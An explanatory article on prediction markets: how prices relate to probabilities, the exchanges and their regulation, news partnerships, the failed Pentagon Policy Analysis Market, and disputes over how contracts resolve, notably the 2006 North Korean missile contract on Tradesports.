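# Prediction markets as sources of truth: how disputed election results and market manipulation are handled in practice

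## What a prediction market is, and why people quote it as evidence

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a stated future event, such as who wins a Senate seat, whether two governments sign a ceasefire by the end of the month, or what inflation figure a statistics office publishes. The price of a contract moves as people buy and sell, and many readers treat it as a running estimate of how likely the event is. Academics ran small prediction markets for decades. Since the 2024 US presidential election, two American companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, have turned them into a large business, and broadcasters and newspapers now quote their prices next to opinion polls. Some people even cite a market's payout as proof of what happened.

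### One trade, in numbers

Suppose an exchange lists the contract "Will the Democratic candidate win this Senate race?" and it trades at 62 cents. A buyer pays $62 for 100 Yes contracts. If the outcome is Yes, each contract pays $1, so she receives $100 and makes a $38 profit. If it is No, she loses her $62. The person on the other side of the trade has in effect bought 100 No contracts at 38 cents each, and whoever is right receives the combined $100. No bookmaker sets the odds. Kalshi users trade against one another and not against a house, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi's Tarek Mansour wants to "depolarize the conversation"* (2026) explains.

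Traders' expected gains link the price to a probability. A buyer who puts the chance of Yes at *p* expects her 100 contracts to pay 100 × *p* dollars on average. They cost $62, so she expects a profit only if *p* is above 0.62. A trader who puts the chance at 0.55 has reason to buy No, since 100 No contracts cost him $38 and he expects $45 back. Buyers of Yes push the price up and buyers of No push it down until the money on the two sides balances. At a price of 62 cents, a trader expects to break even if he puts the chance of Yes at 62%, and people shorten this to "a 62% chance".

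A contract's price only approximates the probability of an event. If 100 contracts cost $62 and pay out in a year, a buyer could instead put the $62 in a bank at 4% and have about $64.50 by then. Unless the exchange pays interest too, a careful buyer therefore wants a probability nearer 64.5% before buying. Fees have the same effect. The price also depends on how much money people bet, so a trader with a million dollars and a hunch can move it more than a thousand people with ten dollars each and good reasons. Buyers can also sell before the outcome is known. If the price rises to 80 cents the next week, the buyer can sell for an $18 profit without waiting for the result.

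People commonly mistake a price for a share of the vote. In CBS News' *Polymarket CEO says his prediction market is "the most accurate thing"*, Polymarket's founder and chief executive, Shayne Coplan, recalled that people who saw 70–30 for Donald Trump in 2024 objected that no election would end 70–30. The figure was Trump's chance of winning, which can be high even in a close race. People also mistake any large-sounding number for a forecast of Yes. Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, describe a January 2026 CNN segment in which the network's data analyst, Harry Enten, said a Kalshi price of 43% meant a "very high chance" that Trump would acquire part of Greenland. That may be high for an event of that kind, but traders still thought it was more likely not to happen.

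Heavy favorites also sometimes lose. In August 2026 both big exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied, "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Lopes Lara was right about the probability, but by the same reasoning a single correct call doesn't show that a market's prices are accurate. Only a long run of contracts can show whether 95-cent prices are reliable.

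### Price, resolution and settlement

When someone writes that "the market has it as a Yes", they may mean the price, the resolution or the settlement. The price is what the contract trades at until trading stops. The resolution is the decision that the outcome is Yes, No or something else, and the settlement is the payment that follows.

An election contract's price can approach $1 weeks before the exchange settles the contract. The price may climb to 97 cents within an hour of the polls closing and to 99 cents when news agencies name a winner, while the contract is still open. Columbia Journalism Review reported that betting on Kalshi's midterm contracts continues until the elected officials are sworn in. A figure that a reader sees in November is therefore still a market price, however close to $1, and the exchange has not yet decided the outcome.

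Prediction market companies blur the difference between a market price and a newsroom's call. When Kalshi announced its partnership with CNN, it said it had "called" the New York mayoral election eight minutes after polls closed, hours before the media. *Polymarket CEO Shayne Coplan says he founded the popular prediction market* (Lake, 2024) reproduces a post Coplan wrote after the 2024 presidential election, saying that Polymarket had "single-handedly called the election before anything else". In a newsroom, a call is a declaration by analysts who have examined the count and are accountable if they are wrong. On the exchanges, traders bid up a price, which is useful and quick but different from a call.

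A price is evidence of what people with money at stake expect. A resolution shows what the decider found when applying the contract's written rules. Settlement shows only that the exchange has treated the question as closed, and adds no evidence about the event.

### The exchanges that recur

Six real-money markets come up often. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, has some authority over most of the American ones.

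The Iowa Electronic Markets, the oldest of the six, date from 1988, according to Newswise. Business faculty at the University of Iowa run them on a small scale for research and teaching, according to the markets' *About IEM*. They operate under no-action relief, a commitment CFTC staff made in 1993 not to pursue the university for running an unregistered exchange as long as it keeps to certain conditions. Tradesports and its sister site Intrade belonged to a Dublin company that took American customers without US registration. The CFTC sued in 2012, and Intrade closed the next year. Betfair, which opened in London in 2000 and now belongs to the gambling group Flutter, is a betting exchange with a British gambling licence.

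PredictIt began as a not-for-profit project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Following the Iowa model, the CFTC (2014) let it accept American traders without registering. Aristotle, a US political-data company, runs it day to day. In 2025 the CFTC agreed to let the university transfer the market to an American nonprofit, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*. Bloomberg Government's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026) reports that Aristotle still controlled the market in March 2026.

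Kalshi, which Lopes Lara and Tarek Mansour founded in 2018, chose to operate under regulation. In 2020 the CFTC approved it as a designated contract market, the full licence for a futures exchange. *Betting on the future* (Reynolds Center for Business Journalism, 2026) treats the approval as a turning point for the industry.

Polymarket has two exchanges. Coplan launched the first, now Polymarket International, in 2020 without registering it, paid a $1.4 million penalty to the CFTC, and agreed to keep Americans out. Many got in anyway with software that hides a computer's location. The exchange runs on a blockchain, takes cryptocurrency and is outside the CFTC's supervision. At the end of 2025 the company opened a separate exchange, Polymarket US, which takes dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and offers a much narrower range of contracts, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes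 race to win back trust* (2026). The international exchange traded $9 billion in April 2026 and the American one $1.3 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), so a "Polymarket price" in a news story usually comes from the unregulated exchange. In October 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) noted a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into how US users reach the international exchange.

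Whether prediction markets are finance or gambling is still in legal dispute in the United States. The CFTC claims exclusive jurisdiction over the exchanges, according to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), and has sued states that want to regulate them.

### How much money

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket was below $5 billion in September 2025. It reached $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Most of this trading is on sport. Pew Research Center found that politics has made up 4% of volume on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket since mid-2024.

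These totals are larger than the amounts people bet. Pew values every traded contract at $1, its face value, whatever its price, so the trade above counts as $100 although the buyer paid $62. A hundred contracts at 5 cents also count as $100, although they cost $5. If the buyer resells her contracts, they count again. Comparing these totals with the amount bet at American sportsbooks, about $14 billion a month in 2025, therefore overstates the exchanges' relative size.

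Published figures for betting on the November 2026 midterm elections differ by more than a factor of ten. Pew's count, reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), is the broadest for the two companies combined. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), published the morning after the election, gives a narrower figure for election day's contests and a separate one for Kalshi. KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* reports a much smaller count by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a Washington research group.

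| Who reports it | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Radde | All 2026 US elections on Kalshi and Polymarket, to 4 November | $2.7 billion |
| Reuters | The elections of 3 November | over $1.48 billion |
| Reuters | Kalshi's election markets, whole cycle | over $2.5 billion (2024 cycle: $1.3 billion) |
| KSL | Congressional races on Kalshi and both Polymarket exchanges, to 30 September | over $220 million (2024 cycle: $92 million) |

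If Kalshi's $2.5 billion covered only the midterms, Polymarket would account for just $0.2 billion of Pew's $2.7 billion, so Kalshi's figure probably includes contracts on other elections. Anyone quoting either figure should say which one it is. By Pew's measure, people traded far less on the midterms than the $8.5 billion they traded on the 2024 elections, and less than the $3.1 billion they had already traded on the 2028 presidential race. Pew's total for the whole midterm cycle is about a twentieth of all trading on the two exchanges in July 2026 alone.

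Trading is also concentrated in a minority of markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at more than 21,000 markets on the congressional elections and found that only 16% were about who would win, while 58% were about the margin. Most of the volume was nonetheless in the who-wins markets. Many of the others hardly traded, so a price on an obscure question may rest on a handful of trades.

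### Selling prices as truth

The day after the 2024 election, Coplan wrote, "The global truth machine is here, powered by the people." He later told CBS that Polymarket was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, writing for a rival forecasting firm, disputes that, at least for central bank decisions. Kalshi describes itself as "the definitive source for staying informed about the future".

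News organisations have made these descriptions more credible by publishing the markets' prices, on varying terms. CNN made Kalshi its exclusive supplier of prediction data in December 2025 and pays no licence fee, Mansour told Axios (*CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi*, 2025). The same article lists a Polymarket feed at Yahoo Finance, and deals that a smaller firm, Galactic, has with *Time* and *Sports Illustrated*. In January 2026 Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced an exclusive arrangement that puts Polymarket's prices into the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*. CBS began showing Kalshi's odds beside its own polling that autumn. *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their "Prediction Market Sponsor," Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the network's announcement, which called Kalshi "our prediction market sponsor".

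CNBC's tie goes furthest, since the network holds a minority stake in Kalshi and earns money when its viewers become Kalshi customers. Rupar and Legum found at least 22 CNBC articles about Kalshi that didn't disclose this. They also counted at least 115 CNN segments built on Kalshi's odds between December 2025 and July 2026. Because of such ties, a price's appearance on the news is weak evidence that an editor judged it worth reporting, though the ties don't make the price wrong. Keys (2026) reported in *Researchers* that university researchers warned the ties could further reduce public trust in the newsrooms.

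A company's social media feed is also separate from its prices. On 3 August 2026, Polymarket's main account on X posted that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require identification at city-owned grocery stores. He had announced no such requirement, and Popular Information's *The "truth machine" is lying to you* put the post's audience at 19.6 million views. In June, another post gave Karen Bass a 64% chance and added that the Los Angeles mayoral election was the next day. The next day's vote was a primary. The 64% was genuine, but it came from a contract on who would eventually become mayor, which the post didn't mention.

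### The case for trusting a price, and the doubt

The argument for taking prices seriously is that traders have a financial incentive to be right. Someone who has studied the early returns and thinks the true chance is 80% can buy 1,000 contracts at 62 cents and expect to make $180. Her buying pushes the price toward 80 cents. Someone who trades on a bad theory loses money, whereas a pundit with the same theory loses nothing. "You make money if you're right. You lose money if you're wrong," as Coplan puts it. The economist Koleman Strumpf, in WTOP's *What Are Prediction Markets?* (2026), calls the markets "the best forecasting mechanism we have" for many uncertain events.

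A market price's value as evidence depends on whether any of the traders know something about the outcome. Traders read the polls and the news, and news reports now quote market prices, so a poll and a price that agree are rarely independent evidence. In the Wisconsin primary, both the polls and the exchanges were wrong. Nate Silver, the statistician who joined Polymarket as an adviser in 2024, wrote afterward that people should stop treating the markets "as magic" and that the markets were no good substitute for polls.

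The deeper doubt is about how the markets settle, because someone must declare what happened before traders can be paid. For elections, the markets often rely on the same institutions they are supposed to have overtaken. In March 2026 Kalshi announced that the Associated Press, the news agency whose vote counts American broadcasters rely on, would supply it with counts and race calls. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi's AP Deal Is a Credibility Win* notes that the deal came just after a dispute over Kalshi's contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" of Iran. On Polymarket's international exchange, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes.

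Traders know all this and price it in. Strictly, a buyer at 62 cents is betting that the decider will resolve the contract Yes, which is usually as good as betting on the event. But the price alone can't distinguish between two quite different situations. In one, the event has a 62% chance and the decider is sure to judge it correctly. In the other, the event has a 90% chance, but if it happens, the decider has only about a 69% chance of accepting it under the contract's wording (0.90 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62).

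## Early markets on terrorism, war and missiles, 2001 to 2013

In July 2006 a contract on a North Korean missile test traded at about a third of its full value, two weeks after North Korea had fired seven missiles. Traders doubted that the exchange, Tradesports, would accept the launches under its own rules, though almost nobody doubted that they had happened. The price had become a forecast of the exchange's decision. An earlier attempt at markets on war had failed for a different reason. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a plan for its own exchange a day after two senators attacked it, before anyone had to decide how such contracts would pay out.

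### The Pentagon's market on the Middle East

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for risky research that might help the US military. In May 2001 it asked firms to show whether markets that had worked elsewhere, such as the Iowa election markets, could forecast things the Pentagon cared about. Net Exchange, a San Diego firm, developed the system. According to Reason (2003), the concept came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. By 2003 the system was called the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) and had a website.

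The argument on the website began with oil futures, which Middle East analysts already watched for hints of war. Looney (2004) notes in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* that oil prices before the 2003 invasion of Iraq implied a high chance of conflict. But oil prices also respond to economic growth and producers' decisions, which makes them an imprecise signal of war. PAM's designers wanted people to trade directly on the underlying questions.

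Looney, who taught national security affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes three kinds of contract. The first would follow quarterly indices of economic health, civil stability and military disposition in Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey, along with US involvement in each. The second would follow wider indicators of conflict, such as the likelihood of a regime change in Syria. The third would cover specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine in the first quarter of 2005. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives the growth of Egypt's non-oil output as a typical question, which is about economics rather than terrorism.

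PAM would also have let people trade on combinations of events, which ordinary exchanges didn't offer. The website illustrated this with made-up prices for whether the Jordanian monarchy would be overthrown and whether the Iraqi regime would still be in place after a month of hostilities.

| | Iraqi regime persists | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
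| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

On its own, the overthrow contract costs 35 cents. If the Iraqi regime persists, the chance of an overthrow is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. If the regime falls, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. An intelligence analyst would learn from these prices that traders saw the two issues as closely connected, and roughly how closely, which the 35-cent price alone would not show.

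DARPA planned to open trading on 1 October 2003 with 1,000 traders and to have at least 10,000 by January. New markets often stall because nobody wants to make the first offer, so the government would have stood ready to buy and sell, losing money on average to better-informed traders. Bets would have been limited to $100, and Looney quotes the journalist Peter Coy, who called the losses a small price for "a snapshot of expert opinion".

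Most of the evidence that such prices would be useful came from other markets. Supporters of markets often cite the Challenger disaster of 1986, after which share traders quickly singled out Morton Thiokol, the contractor that had made the faulty part, months before an official panel did. Looney contrasts this with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Shares in Thiokol's new owner fell by nearly 12% and Lockheed Martin's by only about 3%, yet investigators' attention turned to foam on fuel tanks that a Lockheed unit had made. Traders may have sold shares in Thiokol's new owner simply because they remembered Challenger.

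### Two senators and a website

On 28 July 2003, three days before traders could start to register, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference. The transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), records Dorgan reading sample contracts from DARPA's site on the overthrow of the king of Jordan, a North Korean missile attack, US recognition of Palestine, and the assassination of Yasser Arafat. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism".

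The senators' main objection was moral, but they had practical ones too. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel if he learned that the US government was running bets on his overthrow. Wyden pointed out that anyone could register with a user name, and that DARPA promised not to see traders' identities. A terrorist could therefore profit from an attack he was planning, or trade the other way to mislead the Americans. DARPA had spent $600,000, and the White House wanted $8 million over the next two years. When a reporter asked whom the senators had consulted at DARPA, Wyden said he had received a general briefing on the agency's programs, but that "we are basing today's statement on the Web site alone".

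The next day DARPA cancelled the project. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the agency's director, Tony Tether, said the money would go to "other more fruitful pursuits", and that the Republican majority leader, Bill Frist, had written to two committee chairmen about the funding.

The Los Angeles Times (2003) quoted a statement in which DARPA had defended the project and listed two questions it had not answered. One was whether adversaries could manipulate the prices, and the other was whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. The second question is awkward for any market meant to serve as a warning. A trader who correctly expects an attack and buys Yes will lose money if the rising price leads the police to look harder and stop the attack, because the contract then pays nothing.

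John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose DARPA office ran the project, offered his resignation within the week and left in mid-August. Tradesports had meanwhile listed a contract on whether he would be out by the end of August. It traded at around 40 out of 100 early on.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the senators had described something that didn't exist. In *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007), he traced the notorious examples to sample screens that formed a faint backdrop to the website's text. Charles Polk, one of the designers, had put the assassination, the missile attack and the overthrow in less than 2% of the area of two of those screens, as "colorful examples" of miscellaneous items. Hanson added that Poindexter, an easy target because of his part in the Iran–Contra affair, had little to do with the project.

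Looney largely agrees with Hanson. Assassinations were never officially on the list, and Looney thinks PAM's operators would probably never have offered them. Hanson is therefore right about most of the plan, and anyone who calls PAM "the Pentagon's terrorism market" is repeating a misleading description from a press conference. Hanson's reply is weaker on the third kind of contract. DARPA meant to add contracts on specific events as situations arose, and a regime change in Syria is not so far from the overthrow of a king. The senators mistook examples for the product itself, but those examples came from DARPA's own website.

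Looney also argues that terrorists couldn't have made much money on PAM, since bets were limited to $100, and that anyone who wanted to profit from an attack could already trade oil or airline shares on a far larger scale. If a terrorist did trade on PAM, his buying would raise the price and tip off the Pentagon at little expense. This argument doesn't cover a terrorist who trades to mislead, since he doesn't mind losing $100.

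Hanson later went further and defended the version the senators had attacked. Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found it somewhat plausible that markets could draw out information about terrorists' methods and targets. But he thought it would be much better to use such markets to estimate how a change in the Homeland Security budget would affect the harm terrorists do.

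### Private exchanges did it anyway

The closure of PAM stopped a government from running such a market, but did not affect Tradesports in Dublin. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) pointed out within days that similar markets had already covered the toppling of Saddam Hussein. John Delaney, the chief executive of Tradesports, argued that 20,000 people from eleven countries trading on whether Saddam would be captured by the end of September would probably make a very good predictor. By 2006 people could also trade on whether the United States would bomb Iran, whether Hamas would recognise Israel, and whether Osama bin Laden would be captured, according to a column by the investment writer Donald Luskin reproduced in Ritholtz's *To the Pink Sheets! Tradesports' Bad Call* (2006).

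These contracts were a poor test of Delaney's argument, because few people traded them. Chris Masse, a blogger who followed the exchanges closely, told Ritholtz that only sport, celebrity news and US presidential politics drew high volumes. (Some people also suspected traders of moving the price of the presidential contracts on purpose.) Crooked Timber's *Actually Existing Terrorism Futures* looked at the terrorism contracts on Tradesports and concluded that they added nothing valuable.

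According to the Bayesian Investor Blog, a speaker at a conference on prediction markets showed that Tradesports prices made Osama bin Laden's capture twice as likely in October 2004 as in November, when the US presidential election took place at the start of the month. Traders may have believed that the government could time the capture, or a few enthusiasts for that theory may have set the price in a thin market. An analyst can't tell which from the price alone.

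### Seven missiles and no confirmation

The missile contract would pay 100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July 2006, and 0 otherwise. Intrade and Tradesports shared a trading platform, so writers at the time used both names for the same contract. A trader's letter in National Review quotes the rule that the source for confirming both the launch and the exit from airspace "will be the US Department of Defence".

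On 4 July, American time, North Korea fired its missiles, including a long-range Taepodong-2 that failed after about 40 seconds. The contract was still trading the next day. skirchner (2006), in *North Korean Missile Launches for Fun and Profit II*, wondered whether the exchange was waiting for confirmation or was "just asleep" because of the holiday.

It was waiting because the Pentagon had not explicitly said that the missiles left North Korean airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. The Pentagon had acknowledged the launches and said that the missiles came down in the Sea of Japan, but in principle a missile can fall into that sea within the 12-mile limit. Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, had said on the record on 4 July that the missiles had left North Korean airspace, but the White House was not the source named in the rules.

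On 10 July, skirchner (2006) wrote in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* that without Pentagon confirmation the exchange would pay nothing "even if more missiles are launched". In a 17 July statement, added to the post as an update, the exchange wrote that it had sought direct confirmation from the Department of Defense but received none, and that it would not settle any contract on "third party non-verifiable confirmations".

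The letter-writer in *National Review* had last seen the contract trade at 33.5. Since the launch had already happened, nearly all the remaining uncertainty was about decisions in Dublin and Washington. A buyer at that price only needed to believe that the exchange had a better than one-in-three chance of paying. Someone who took the price for the chance of a missile test would have been badly wrong, because newspapers had already reported the launch.

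skirchner noticed something else about the trading. After the launches people sold more contracts than earlier buyers could have been cashing in, so some of the sellers were making fresh bets on No. Presumably they had read the rule. Some of the people buying from them may only have read the news.

Traders argued for the rest of July. On the 25th the exchange introduced new procedures for settlement disputes, as Chicago Boyz's *Prediction Market Problems* records, but these did not help the buyers. By the end of the month no confirmation had satisfied the exchange, and the contract expired at zero.

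### The purpose of the contract against its letter

The best record of the argument is a Google Groups thread that began on 18 July. In *north korean contract*, james (2006) argued that the contract was really about whether North Korea would act with clear aggression toward its neighbours, with the airspace as the measure and the Pentagon as the judge. He argued that the contract should go to 0 because the Pentagon had chosen to stay vague, perhaps to leave room for negotiation, and that the price of 33.5 supported his view.

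That last step is circular. The price was low because traders feared the exchange would refuse to pay. If the exchange had then treated the low price as a reason to refuse, it would have confirmed their fear. The trader who posted as sftweeindieguy made nearly this point in reply, saying the price reflected fear that Tradesports would "continue to screw it up". In his view the contract was plainly about whether North Korea would test any missiles. It had tested seven, and a White House spokesman had said they flew about 275 miles.

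Another participant, ahawkman, argued for following the contract's wording. If Tradesports paid the buyers because the spirit of the contract "appears to have been met", the sellers would justifiably complain, because they had sold relying on a published rule and the Pentagon had not yet given its verification. A reader of Chicago Boyz said more bluntly that the contract was badly written and that the people who bet on it should have seen that.

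The letter supported the exchange less than this suggests, though. sftweeindieguy pointed out that the Pentagon belongs to the administration that had confirmed the flights, that its public inquiry office stood by the White House's account, and that one of its spokesmen had confirmed the facts to a trader by email. The clause that traders quoted names the Department of Defense as the source but doesn't specify how the department must give its confirmation. The requirement that confirmation be "direct" and addressed to the exchange appears in the statement of 17 July, after the missiles had landed. The exchange was right to insist on its source, but it chose the strictest available test of what that source had said, and nobody could have learned that test from the clause.

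In August, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *A Predictions Markets Mess* (Fortnow, 2006) that the market no longer predicted whether a launch would occur, only "whether the DoD would acknowledge it". The Chicago Boyz author, whose blog earned commission as a Tradesports affiliate, had made a similar point in July, calling it a contract on the exchange's own decision-making. Twenty years later, Fortnow's blog, Computational Complexity (2026), still used the case to show how hard it is to define when a market pays.

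Delaney gave two accounts. Midas Oracle's *Did BetFair mess the expiry of the 2006 US Senate prediction markets* quotes him as writing, "We experienced an issue with our North Korean market definition." In a later interview, which Midas Oracle's *Copernican Principle* page reproduces in part, he said the market had been on whether the US government would "formally report" a test. A trader disputed this. If that had been the question from the start, the definition would not have been an issue.

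Masse ran Midas Oracle and was not neutral, since by his own account Delaney had made it known that Masse lost $10,000. But his complaints about procedure are specific. The exchange apologised and promised reforms but paid no compensation, and unlike Betfair, it did not belong to an outside arbitration service to which traders could appeal.

Masse did not always favour a contract's purpose over its wording. In November 2006 Betfair had a contract on which party would have more seats in the US Senate. It treated the result as a tie, although the Democrats took control with the help of two independents. The British blogger Mike Smithson objected, partly because Betfair had earlier told a Member of Parliament in writing that it would count one of the two, Joe Lieberman, as a Democrat. Masse sided with Betfair because the contract was about seats, not control, which he thought was clear to anyone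 who could read English. He wanted a contract's plain question and its rules to mean the same thing.

Masse told Fortnow that naming a single source in advance had caused the trouble, and that a judge should be free to use any good source. That freedom makes settlement less predictable, because traders have to guess which evidence the judge will find convincing. Later exchanges have moved in his direction. A 2025 contract on a North Korean launch, listed in Struct's *North Korea missile launch by December 31*, accepts official statements, reports from international monitors and reputable news media.

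Peter (2006), who had not traded the contract himself, wrote in *Tradesports Claim Definition* that he preferred to have the exchange pay both sides. Each buyer and seller together fund only one payout of 100, so the exchange would have had to find another 100 for each pair. Chris Hibbert, another writer on these markets, objected that this would encourage traders to protest every close call. Peter replied that traders already had enough reason to protest, and that the exchange would learn from the expense to write clearer contracts.

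### The regulator and the end of Intrade

Tradesports had no regulator to which the missile traders might have taken their case. The CFTC's dispute with the company was about where and to whom it sold its contracts. In October 2005 the CFTC found that Trade Exchange Network, the company behind Tradesports and Intrade, was letting Americans trade options that US law confined to registered exchanges, and ordered it to stop. To operate legally, the company applied that year to open a regulated exchange in the United States. It still had no decision in July 2008, when Delaney wrote to the CFTC to ask about Intrade's status and mentioned that most of its roughly 82,000 members lived in the United States. He died near the summit of Everest in May 2011.

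On 26 November 2012, the CFTC sued Intrade and Trade Exchange Network in federal court in Washington. CFTC (2012) lists three charges. The first is that the companies offered Americans unregistered options from September 2007 to June 2012 on gold, currencies, economic statistics and "whether specific acts of war would occur". The second is that they filed false annual forms stating that only eligible traders could buy the options. The third is that Trade Exchange Network broke the 2005 order. None of the charges concerned how the exchange decided outcomes.

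Intrade announced that it would exclude Americans and closed their accounts on 23 December. Trading collapsed, and on 10 March 2013 the company suspended it entirely, saying it was investigating possible financial irregularities. It talked for a while about relaunching, but by August 2014 it thought this very unlikely and planned to refund customers and close their accounts by the end of the year. Anyone who held a contract in March 2013 had run the risk that the exchange would stop before the event, which they could not have learned from reading the rules.

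On 31 July 2015 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled for the CFTC without a trial on the first charge and on the breach of the 2005 order. CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders "Prediction Market" Companies to Pay* (2018) reports that Americans had been able to trade 5,503 prohibited contracts. The company had never blocked American customers from 2,027 of these, and it had put up blocks on others and then lifted them. The CFTC dropped the remaining charge, and the companies gave up almost $250,000, which went to US customers. On 5 July 2018 the judge set the penalty at $3 million, citing the companies' "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order. Intrade had by then been closed to traders for more than five years.

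## Reading the contract: the question, the source and the deadline

Buyers of the 2006 missile contract lost their money because of a clause about who had to confirm the launch. Exchanges now write longer rules, but anyone using a contract as evidence still has to check exactly what counts as Yes, which source decides the outcome, when the deadline is, and what the exchange does if that source never makes a statement. News reports usually give only the contract's title and price.

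### The title and the binding text

Polymarket tells its users that a market's title describes the question, while the written rules beneath it define the outcome. The two differ in Kalshi's contract on the next presidential election. The listing, as copied in Solflare's *2028 U.S. Presidential Election winner?*, has a title about winning the election, but under its rules J.D. Vance's contract pays if he is the next person inaugurated for the term that begins in 2029. The 19 cents shown for Vance in that copy is therefore, strictly, a price on his taking the oath, and a candidate can win the election and then die or withdraw before January.

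Polymarket sometimes edits a market's title after trading has started, but the full description governs either way, according to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*, part of a handbook written by the site's community. The guide also describes a market about which words Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would use at a July press conference. One option was "Step/Stepping Down", and traders could not tell whether "step" in another sense would count. Polymarket announced that it would not.

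Not every line of a formal rule binds the exchange, either. Kalshi's *TRUMPADMINOFFICIAL*, the terms for a contract on officials of the Trump administration, includes directions for finding the source on the White House website. Kalshi says these directions are provided for convenience, are not part of the binding terms, and may be clarified at any time. The terms also say that Kalshi ignores any revision the source makes after the contract expires, so a later White House correction would not change the payout.

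### Whose word counts

A rule can name a resolution source, the body whose statement decides the outcome, or it can accept "a consensus of credible reporting". A named source is predictable but can stay silent, as the Pentagon did about North Korean airspace in 2006. A consensus rule still works when officials are silent, but someone has to weigh the evidence. Polymarket's contract on Trump's inauguration in January 2025 used both. According to Struct's copy of the rule, the primary source was information from the US government, but a consensus of credible reporting would also count. The rule gave no instruction for a conflict between the two.

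If a contract's rules don't specify the source, the exchange chooses it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a paper on trading by AI agents, describes a Kalshi contract that depended on a ranking of AI models, where several plausible rankings can disagree on the same day. The paper treats the outcome as the operator's choice of ranking rather than a fact an outsider could check, and the researchers excluded the contract from their agent's trades.

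The best evidence on which rules lead to disputes comes from Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*. They collected 802,863 closed Polymarket contracts and, for 529,408 of them, could see whether anyone had formally challenged the outcome. Of those, 1,634 had been challenged, or about one in 320. They then sorted the contracts by the kind of source in the rules.

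| What the rules rely on | Contracts | Share that traders disputed |
|---|---|---|
| An automated price feed on the blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| A sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| A financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No source that the researchers could identify | 12,746 | 1.01% |

Contracts on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a certain word had a dispute rate of 1.64%. Allowing for subject and date, the odds of a dispute were still roughly five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those that relied on a mechanical feed. A low dispute rate shows that traders accepted the answer, but it is little evidence of whether the source was right. Contracts with a paywalled source had lower odds of a dispute than those with a freely available one, perhaps because fewer people could check it.

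Disputes were also linked to wording. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with at least one clause on edge cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, yet among contracts with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with fewer disputes. The researchers think contract writers add these clauses when they foresee trouble. These findings don't prove that better drafting prevents disputes, since hard questions may need more complicated rules. Still, a lone clause about postponement is a reason to read the rest of the contract more carefully.

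### The deadline, and what happens if nobody speaks

If a contract covers a ceasefire by 30 June and the two sides sign on 1 July, the contract resolves No. Someone who cites that resolution as evidence that the talks failed would be wrong. An early deadline frees traders' money sooner but leads to more cases in which the event happens shortly after the deadline.

A contract's resolution date is a poor guide to when the event happened, because a contract can resolve well afterward, depending on how quickly someone proposes an outcome and whether anyone objects. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the contract's rule.

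Rules also need a fallback in case the named source doesn't report a result, and even contracts on the same election can have different ones. The fallback for Polymarket's main 2024 presidential contract was the inauguration. For its contract on whether Trump would win exactly five swing states, copied in Orrery's *Will Trump win 5 swing states?*, it was official certification. The popular-vote contract, copied in Orrery's *Will Trump get over 50% of the Popular Vote?*, had two fallbacks, first the United States Elections Project's vote totals and then "another credible resolution source" that it did not name.

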